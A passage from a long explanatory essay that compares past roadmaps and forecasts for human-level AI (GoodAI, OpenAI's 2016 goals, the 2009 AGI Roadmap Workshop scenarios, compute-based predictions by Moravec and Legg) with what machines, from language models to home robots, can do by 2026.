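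GoodAI later changed direction. In 2018 its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, said in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence* (Velinger, 2018) that the recent success of neural networks, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power, was still in narrow AI and "not the way humans learn". By late 2022 GoodAI was adapting language models for use as agents, and in 2024 it reported that GPT-4 was better at continual learning when connected to a long-term memory. In June 2026 it was looking for partners to test an autonomous drone (GoodAI, 2026). Its ten-year timeline had ended in summer 2025 without human-level AI, though the words "as little as" made ten years an optimistic limit rather than a best guess. Rosa had again said ten years when asked for a year at a 2018 conference, but admitted that he really had no idea. Mikolov guessed 50 years.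 Robitzski warned in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* that some of the answers in that round were jokes.

### OpenAI's four goals

In June 2016, six months after its launch, OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals without target dates. It hoped that working on these goals would produce general learning algorithms.

| Goal | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
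| One evolving measure of how well an agent achieves its user's goals across games, robotics and language | Released Universe, a large collection of computer tasks, in December 2016, and later abandoned it | Not met; developers report scores on many separate tests |
| An off-the-shelf robot that does basic housework | Trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, but had disbanded the robotics team by 2021 | Not met by OpenAI; other companies' robots do some chores unreliably |
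| An agent that carries out complex tasks described in words and asks when they are unclear | Released ChatGPT in 2022, then agents that browse the web and write software | Largely met |
| A single agent that can solve any game in the measure | Trained systems for particular games, such as Dota 2 | Not met by OpenAI; partly met by Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 |

OpenAI had the least idea how to achieve its language goal. It wrote that promising algorithms existed for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. For games and robots, it could already point to techniques that seemed to be working.

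Universe offered more than a thousand games, MIT Technology Review reported, and it also included websites. Agents were to operate these from the pixels on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. They learned very little, because an agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it had come far too early. He said that computer-using agents work now because their developers start from a language model, which Universe's agents lacked.

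### From the transformer to agents

The first step towards such models came in 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, a network they had designed for translation. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and squeezed everything so far into a summary of fixed size. A transformer lets each word draw directly on the others. Take the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every word *j* and turns the matches into weights that add up to one:

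*w*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. The result for "it" is the average of all the values, using these weights. If "trophy" gets a high weight, information about the trophy flows into "it". Nobody programs in what counts as a match, because the network learns this in training. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors and made much larger networks practical. None of the four plans anticipated this design. Mikolov and colleagues admitted that they had no concrete proposal for the network, and both they and GoodAI leaned towards ones that grow.

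The second step was to train transformers to predict the next word on a very large scale. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. People don't have to label anything, because the correct answer is already in the text. OpenAI had an early sign of what this could do in 2017, when a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews was found to contain a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the average penalty fell smoothly as models grew. With enough data, it was roughly proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times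 larger had a penalty about 16% lower. Developers could therefore estimate a bigger model's penalty before building it, which made it reasonable to spend large sums on one, although the formula doesn't predict which abilities the model will have.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Most surprisingly, it could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), with no change to its parameters. Given some worked sums, it got almost all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It could also use an invented word in a sensible sentence after reading a definition. This comes close to what Mikolov and colleagues had asked for, a machine that handles a new request after a single example. But their Learner would have stored the new skill permanently, while GPT-3 lost it once the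 examples were no longer in its input.

GPT-3 was also awkward to use. It continued text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI's solution, in a 2022 model called InstructGPT, began by training the model on good answers written by people. Then people compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learned to give each answer a score *r* so that the probability of someone preferring A to B was

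1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards high-scoring answers. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT used the same method. Mikolov and colleagues had come closest to predicting this step because they wanted users to control the machine's rewards, but they had not thought of training a second network to stand in for the users.

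From 2024, developers added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, but the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method in more detail in a January 2025 paper on its R1 model. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is judged against the group's average. If three out of ten attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.3, so training makes the three correct attempts more likely and the other seven less likely. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to over 70%, and the model began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being shown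 how. This training applied DeepMind's original method, rewarding a system in a setting where success is clearly measured, to a model that already knew a great deal.

Agents came from putting such models in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input before it writes the next command. In 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google showed with a method called ReAct that alternating written reasoning with actions worked better than either alone on several tasks. By 2025, companies were selling agents that could search the web for half an hour or edit a large program and run its tests. OpenAI's language goal described what such agents would do but not how they would work. The 2015 roadmap described nearly the same loop, with a Learner that writes commands to its environment, and later to the internet, through the same text channel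 it uses to talk to people.

### What has to be built in

The success of this route bears on the argument Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that a machine needs more than pattern recognition to think. People, they wrote, also build causal models, which explain why things happen and predict what would happen if something changed. Even infants have some intuitive physics, such as the expectation that a hidden object still exists. People also learn compositionally, making new ideas from parts they already have. They gave the example of a DeepMind program that played the Atari game Frostbite for over 900 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. A person could also switch at once to a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the program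 would have needed retraining. The paper left open how much of this a machine should have from the start and how much it could learn.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of the field in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He observed that researchers keep building their own understanding into programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes their programs. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and he thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep using more computation. Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) that people had only moved their ingenuity into designing the networks and preparing the data. Sutton had partly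 conceded this in his essay, where he accepted that vision networks have a few assumptions about images built in.

The evidence now favours the view that networks can learn compositional skills without special machinery. Lake himself, with Marco Baroni of the 2015 roadmap, showed in 2023 that a standard transformer could match people at combining made-up instructions in new ways after training on many small tasks of that kind. It still failed at kinds of combination that its training had not covered. Language models can also pursue a new goal when a user describes it, which answers part of the Frostbite complaint.

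Intuitive physics is less settled. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that a network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos could tell possible from impossible events 98% of the time on one test, where guessing would give 50%. The network had no built-in representation of objects. It predicted an abstract summary of the scene, and models that predicted raw pixels did much worse. That June, Meta's researchers released a harder test with more realistic scenes. Most models scored close to chance on it, while people were almost perfect.

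Lake and colleagues' case seems strongest on causal models. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The result shows that good predictions are weak evidence of causal knowledge. It doesn't show that large models have no such knowledge, because this was a small model built for one purpose.

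Lake and colleagues were also right that people learn from far less data. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, around a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen. Computation has made up for this difference, but models still need much more data than people do.

The best evidence for Sutton's view is R1-Zero, which got better at reasoning through reward alone. DeepSeek had also tried scoring each step of a solution and using a search method like AlphaGo's, and reported that neither worked well enough. The trouble with step-by-step scoring fits Sutton's warning about building in human ideas of good reasoning, but search was one of the two methods he recommended. AlphaFold is also mixed evidence. The 2020 version, which made it famous, relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge about geometry and evolution, and Hassabis told his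 Stanford audience that his team had needed every technique they knew because there was so little data. The 2024 version dropped much of the built-in geometry and was more accurate on many problems.

Sutton doesn't think language models clearly support his argument. He had written that he wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the internet contains much of what people have discovered. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked is a step toward such systems, but so far it has worked best on models that first learned from human text.

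## The seven tests of the 2009 AGI Roadmap Workshop and how machines do on them now

DeepMind, GoodAI and the Facebook researchers each committed to a particular way of learning. The researchers at the AGI Roadmap Workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009 could not agree on how to build AGI, so they looked for tests that any design could attempt. Adams and eleven colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, published the result in 2012.

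The workshop participants started with a map that had two axes. One came from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Infants up to two learn to perceive and move, children from two to six learn to picture things in their minds and to talk, and from six to adolescence they master basic logic and number. After that, they can reason about hypothetical cases. The other axis came from Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people. Children turn speech into silent thought, manage with a teacher's help what they can't yet do alone, and adopt tools such as books and calculators. Human-level AGI is in the far corner of the map, and each test sits between birth and that corner according to how developed a child would have to be to pass it.

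The roadmap has an order but no dates. Adams and colleagues did not intend the order as a fixed sequence for developing skills, because that would have favoured one camp. Logic-based projects tended to start with language and inference, while projects based on neural networks started with perception and movement.

The article mentions seven scenarios but describes only six. The seventh is probably Nilsson's employment criterion, which marks the end point on the map. The group left the detailed tasks and metrics for later, so none of the six has a pass mark and any verdict on them involves some judgement.

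### Learning unfamiliar video games

In the first scenario, a machine has to learn a wide range of video games, including some that its developers had never heard of before the competition. It gets only the picture, sound and controller that a player gets, with no access to the game's code. It receives the score as a signal of pleasure or pain. Adams and colleagues thought even Pong might be too hard to begin with, and put three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life* at the top of the difficulty range.

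DeepMind's program was winning at Pong by 2013. The full version, DQN, appeared in *Nature* in 2015 and played 49 Atari games. It used a neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from making move *a* when the screen shows *s*. After each move, training pulled that estimate towards

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over the moves *a*′ available there. The factor *γ*, 0.99 in DQN, makes later rewards count for less, so a point that is 100 moves away is worth about 0.37 now. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored nothing, because the player must make a long series of correct moves before getting any points.

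DeepMind's Agent57 solved this problem in 2020 by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. For each game, it also learned how large the bonus should be and how far ahead to look. It was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames for the hardest of them, more than 40 years of continuous play. Both programs also trained a new network for each game and were scored on that same game. One method could therefore learn many games, but the scenario requires a machine that can pick up a new one.

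Starting in 2014, an academic contest called the General Video Game AI Competition tested programs on games they had not seen before. Its main track let programs try out moves in a simulator before making them, which the workshop's rules would have forbidden.

Current agents can bring knowledge from one game to another because they are built on language models. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 works from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and can follow some instructions in games it has not trained on, though much less reliably than in familiar ones. Its developers tested whether it followed instructions, not whether it could win. Language models have also finished commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95%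 on ARC-AGI-3* relays a similar claim by the AI company Anthropic for a model that worked only from screenshots. *FireRed* came out in 2004, though, and many guides to it are online.

The best test on unseen games is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

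Solving a game is not enough for a good score. On each level, the machine's score is

(human actions / machine actions)²,

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. This makes trying everything nearly worthless. It also means that a score of 0.5% is compatible with finishing more than one level in 200.

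When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The first published figures had put a Google model ahead with 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two newer models still scored below 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% and solved six of the 25 public practice games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

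The human baseline may have become easier to match. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median player who finished the level. Such a change could raise a score severalfold, but not more than a hundredfold.

Astra has a second score from the same month, 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game state to the model and sends back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the reasoning behind each move, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explained in July, when OpenAI complained about the rule. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long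 histories to fit its input.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affects scores more than the amount of reasoning does. Astra does far better with the adapter and no reasoning than it does at maximum effort without the adapter. Many reports compared 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got on the Standard harness, which credits the new model with gains that came from better memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own launch story made this mistake. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still very large. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at between 97% and 100%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3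 Leaderboard* says that such entries may come from either harness, so they can't be compared with 62.7% either.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models, but the adapter seems closer to what the workshop intended. Adams and colleagues restricted what a contestant could see and press, and did not require it to discard its reasoning after every move. The adapter also contains no tips about the games, which matters because Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, once scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

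With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. Astra worked by writing down each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact private notation.

Still, the scenario is only partly met. ARC-AGI-3 meets the scenario's hardest condition, that the games be new, although developers have known the general format since a preview in the summer of 2025. But its games wait for the player to move, and models can read the screen as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize notes that the rules are fixed and the goals closed-ended, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Nobody has yet shown that a machine can learn a range of unfamiliar, fast three-dimensional games using only the screen and controller.

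### Preschool

The second scenario is a nursery school for a robot or a virtual character, with a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, balls to kick, and a corner for acting. The machine should show roughly the abilities of a young child, and testers can use psychologists' tests for children. In one example from Adams and colleagues, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the machine is asked where Sam thinks the ball is. In another, the machine should learn to build a block pyramid faster from a demonstration with an explanation than from a demonstration alone.

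Language models pass many tests of the first kind. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave them 40 false-belief tasks, each with several variants, including controls in which the character's belief was true. A model solved a task only if it got every variant right. In results he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. But Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had shown in 2023 that such success can be shallow. An older model correctly inferred that someone who reads "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn will expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent. Newer models handle that change, but it would probably never have fooled a child who passes the original test.

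Vision has lagged behind. In January 2026 the BabyVision benchmark tested models on tasks that children can do before they have much language, such as following a tangled line or spotting which shape differs from the others. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below typical six-year-olds, while adults scored 94.1%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may already be smaller.

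All these tests measure what a finished model can do. There is less evidence on whether a machine can learn as a child in a nursery does. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a small network in 2024 on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. The network learned to match some everyday words to pictures, choosing the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. So a child's experience contains enough information for a general learning method to pick up a few word meanings, but the child had learned far more by the same age. Robots also need a lot of teaching. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn a new short task from as few as 100 demonstrations, which was good for a robot but probably more than most nursery teachers would be willing to give.

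This scenario is also partly met. Machines can answer many of the questions, but nobody has shown one that learns all the nursery tasks.

### Reading

In the reading scenario, the machine works through a primary school's reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. It begins with picture books, where the pictures tell much of the story, and moves on to chapter books. It has to say what a text means, turn writing into speech and back, tell fact from fiction, and criticise the book. Adams and colleagues thought criticism would be the part unfamiliar to computer scientists, because it involves the author's purpose, the fairness of the book and the reader's own response.

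Machines passed the primary-school assessments some time ago. In 2018 Google's BERT, an early transformer language model, beat the human score on a popular benchmark in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a short passage. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, better than about 93% of test takers. The SAT is much harder than primary-school assessments. Models like GPT-4 can also interpret pictures, and ordinary software converts text to speech.

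Long books were harder for the models. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues collected pairs of nearly identical statements about recently published novels, one true and one false. A model got credit only for judging both correctly. Given the whole novel, GPT-4o did this for 56% of the pairs, compared with about 97% for human readers and 25% for guessing. Later models did better. The novels were for adults, so this result is no reason to fail a machine on a primary-school test, but it does show that the models read less well than their scores on short passages had suggested.

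If passing the assessments is enough, machines have met the reading scenario more clearly than any of the others. But none did so by working through the curriculum. A language model is trained on picture books, chapter books and doctoral theses all mixed together, and this training is over before anyone gives it a reading test.

### Stories and scenes

The fourth scenario tests whether a machine can turn a story into another form and back. The machine might read a story and retell it as a film, or watch a cartoon and describe in words what happened. Adams and colleagues liked this scenario because children could do the same tasks with the same material, so machines could be compared with them directly.

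Machines can now retell a film in words fairly well. On Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos from a few seconds to an hour long, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 85% correctly in 2025. Such scores can overstate how well a model understands a video, since it can often guess the answer from the question or from a single frame. Researchers at Meta tried to prevent this in June 2025 by using pairs of almost identical videos that share a question but have different answers, and requiring the model to get both right. People did so for 93% of the pairs and the best model tested for 40%, while guessing would give 25%. The questions were about physical events, such as which object hit another.

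In the other direction, programs such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could by 2025 make short films with sound from a written description. Saman Motamed and colleagues tested how well video models follow physics by filming real experiments, such as balls rolling into each other, and having the models continue each film from its opening. The best model scored about 30%, on a scale where 100% means the model's video is as close to the real one as two real repetitions of the experiment are to each other. They found little relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they obeyed physics.

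The scenario is therefore partly met, based on tests that are more than a year old in a fast-moving area. It was designed to compare machines with children on identical material, but that comparison has had little attention. Developers mostly compare their models with adults or with one another.

### School

In the fifth scenario, the machine joins a real high-school class. It appears on a big screen as an animated figure in a simplified copy of the classroom, which sensors keep up to date. If the software for recognising speech and gestures isn't good enough, staff can do that part without the pupils knowing. The machine learns from the same textbook as everyone else. It is judged on its marks, how it goes about its work, how well it gets on with its classmates, and whether they learn more or less because it is there.

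By 2023 GPT-4 was earning top grades in several of the Advanced Placement exams that American high school pupils take for university credit, and by 2025 models had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Adams and colleagues wanted a machine that starts from a few basic concepts and learns the rest from the textbook. GPT-4 had very likely read thousands of textbooks before it took the exams.

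Testing whether a model can learn from a textbook requires a subject it doesn't already know. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all the benefit came from its example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The model also does not retain the language once the book is no longer in its input.

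Another way to measure learning is to test before and after a lesson. Video-MMMU, a benchmark from January 2025, does this with university-level lecture videos. It defines the gain as

(score after − score before) / (100 − score before),

so someone who goes from 40% to 50% has gained a sixth of what there was to gain. People gained 33% from the lectures. The best model gained about 16%, partly because it sometimes got questions wrong after the lecture that it had answered correctly before. Newer models get much higher marks on this benchmark, but a high mark alone doesn't reveal how much they learned from the video.

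The good evidence on how classmates would fare comes from studies of AI tutors, not AI pupils. In a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practise mathematics with GPT-4. These pupils did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues carefully designed an AI physics tutor, and students learned about twice as much with it as in a good ordinary class. So the effect depends mostly on how people set up the system.

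A model could now probably earn the passing marks this scenario requires, but almost no one has tested a model as a pupil who learns alongside others for a year. The scenario is therefore partly met at best.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home, where it has to ring or knock, explain itself, and wait for an invitation. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee as the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to take part but knows nothing about robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It also has to avoid the pets and notice if it has come to the wrong house.

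They thought most ten-year-olds could do this after a week's practice in different homes. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because the only affordable way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

The test is hard because the house is unfamiliar, and most coffee-making robots don't face that difficulty. Two useful results, for example, did not require the robot to find the coffee. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot making coffee with a pod machine after training on about ten hours of human demonstrations. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company with the tidying robot, ran a robot that made espresso for 13 hours, and reported that it succeeded more than 90% of the time. That robot had improved through practice and human corrections on the task.

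Trials in unfamiliar homes have used much simpler tasks. OK-Robot, from researchers at New York University and Meta, picked up named objects and moved them elsewhere. It succeeded 58.5% of the time in ten new homes, and 82% in tidier surroundings, after someone had scanned each home with a phone. A later New York University project got five basic skills, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bag, to work about 90% of the time in new places, with a language model checking each attempt so the robot could try again. Physical Intelligence's tidying robot, which had trained in around a hundred other homes, handled longer jobs such as putting dishes in a sink, but not reliably.

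Making coffee takes many such steps, and errors add up quickly. If it takes 20 steps, each works 95% of the time, and failures can't be corrected, the whole job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes can do better, which is why the retries in the New York University project matter. In late 2025, the winners of a contest in simulated houses, with 50 long household tasks and many demonstrations of each, scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

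Human help is the other problem. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, an employee was controlling it with a virtual-reality headset. It took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X plans for the robot to do more on its own as it collects data. A remote operator would plainly break the workshop's rules, because the operator would be supplying the intelligence the test is meant to measure.

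No robot is known to have passed the coffee test. A language model could explain the visit at the door and ask how the householder takes their coffee, but the published trials suggest that the physical work that follows is the difficult part. A robot would probably fail at opening the right cupboard in an unfamiliar kitchen, or at pouring from a pot it has never seen.

### The wrong order

| Scenario | When a child could do it | How far machines have come | Verdict |
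|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool | Age 2 to 6 | Many of the questions since about 2023; little of the learning | Partly met |
| Reading | From about 6 | The assessments by the early 2020s | Met as a test |
| Coffee | About 10 | Parts of the job | Not met |
| School | Adolescence | Exams since about 2023; no year in class | Partly met |
| Stories and scenes | Spans several stages | Retelling by 2025, with weak physical detail | Partly met |
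| Video games | Spans several stages | Unfamiliar puzzle games in 2026 | Partly met |
| Most paid work (Nilsson) | Adulthood | Much less in physical jobs than in office work | Not met |

Machines gained these abilities in roughly the opposite order to children, who can stack blocks long before they can pass a physics exam. Machines were passing exams for eighteen-year-olds while robots still struggled to clear a table, and they could discuss what Sam believes about the ball before they could reliably follow a tangled line.

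Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, when he wrote that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, so that they feel easy to us, but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. Differences in training data now provide a second explanation. Models can train on the enormous amount people have written about mathematics, law and social life, but hardly anyone has recorded the finger movements used to open a coffee tin.

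Adams and colleagues had partly allowed for this reversal. They said that projects might acquire skills in very different orders, and for the school scenario they let developers leave perception and movement until later. Language-model developers did something similar. But the group still expected the stages of childhood to show how far along a machine was, and the stages don't work for that purpose. Passing a reading test is good evidence that a child has many other abilities, because children acquire them together, but a machine may pass without having the others.

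The BabyLM Challenge also provides some evidence on whether machines benefit from learning in a child's order. Since 2023 it has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child hears by the age of thirteen. Many entrants in the first year sorted the texts from easy to hard, as a school would, but this mostly didn't help. These were small models that learned from text alone, so the result is weak evidence about robots, which may well benefit from practising simple movements first.

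The workshop offered a rough way to measure progress without stages. Its list of human abilities has 14 areas, including memory, reasoning, emotion and "actuation", which covers physical skills and the use of tools. A system that did well on tasks from half of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be almost at AGI. Adams and colleagues worried that somebody might cheat by bundling narrow programs with a switch to choose between them. This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, because a single network handles most of the tasks.

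The bigger problem is that the areas count equally. A machine that did well at everything except actuation would cover 13 of the 14 areas, or 93%, and count as nearly complete, although it couldn't pour a cup of coffee. The score doesn't indicate how long the last area would take, which depends on how quickly robots can learn to use their hands.

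## Dates derived from computing power: Legg, Kurzweil and Cotra

The Knoxville workshop gave forecasters a set of tests in rough order, but no years. Many forecasters who did name a year based it on computing power, which had grown steadily for decades and was easy to plot. They estimated how much computation human-level intelligence needs, extended the trend in how much computation people can afford, and found the year when the trend would reach that amount.

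Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* contains a simple forecast based on computing power. From his work on robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about a billion operations per second to detect edges and movement as the retina does. He multiplied this by ten thousand to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ operations per second. He thought a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

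The hardware arrived roughly twenty years ahead of Moravec's schedule. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of 2009, Legg mentioned that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations per second. Such a machine probably cost a few thousand dollars, though, not one thousand, and nobody had a human-level program to run on it. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the essayist Gwern defends Moravec by pointing out that he treated the hardware as a precondition, and that serious research can only start once people have it. This is fair to Moravec, but it means the graph gives the earliest likely date, and someone still has to guess how long the software will take.

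That guess varies a great deal. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, compiled by a research group that studies AI forecasts, includes many dates based largely on hardware:

| Forecaster and year | Date for human-level AI or beyond | Time allowed for software |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1978 | About 1988 | None, if software kept pace |
| David Waltz, 1988 | About 2037 | Perhaps 20 years after the hardware, due in 2017 |
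| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Before 2023 | Not separate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | Not separate |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Software knowledge also grows exponentially |
| Richard Sutton, 2015 | 50% by 2040 | An even chance of 10 years or less |

Three of these dates have passed without the "singularity" that Vinge and Yudkowsky predicted. Vinge also gave a wider range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not ended yet.

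### Legg's 2025

Throughout the 2000s, Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI for 2025. At the end of 2009 he tried to quantify his uncertainty. His most likely year was still about 2025, but the mean of his estimate was 2028 because he gave a fair amount of probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He also expected that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

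Legg began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years, scored on LINPACK, a test in which a machine solves a large system of equations. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that the growth couldn't last another decade. He predicted that it would continue, and that the top machine would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020. The fastest machine at the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷. The first machine on the official list to pass 10¹⁸ was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in May 2022. He had predicted growth of about 570 times in eleven years, and the actual growth was about 250 times, which is a good result for a forecast of this kind.

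His next figure, 10²⁰ operations per second before 2030, looks much too high on LINPACK, where the leading machine in November 2025, El Capitan, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸. But LINPACK uses very precise arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. For AI, the computing power that Legg expected arrived early. The 100,000 graphics processors that Elon Musk's company xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 could in principle do about 10²⁰ of the less precise operations used in training per second.

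Legg based his date for AGI on more than this graph. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He had spent the year among neuroscientists in London, which persuaded him that the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" with reinforcement learning underneath. The cortex was the hard part, and he didn't expect neuroscientists to explain it in time to be useful. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to do its job. GPT-3 appeared about ten years later, so his guess was in the right direction, although GPT-3 used a transformer, which was not among the methods he listed, and whether it does the job of a cortex is debatable.

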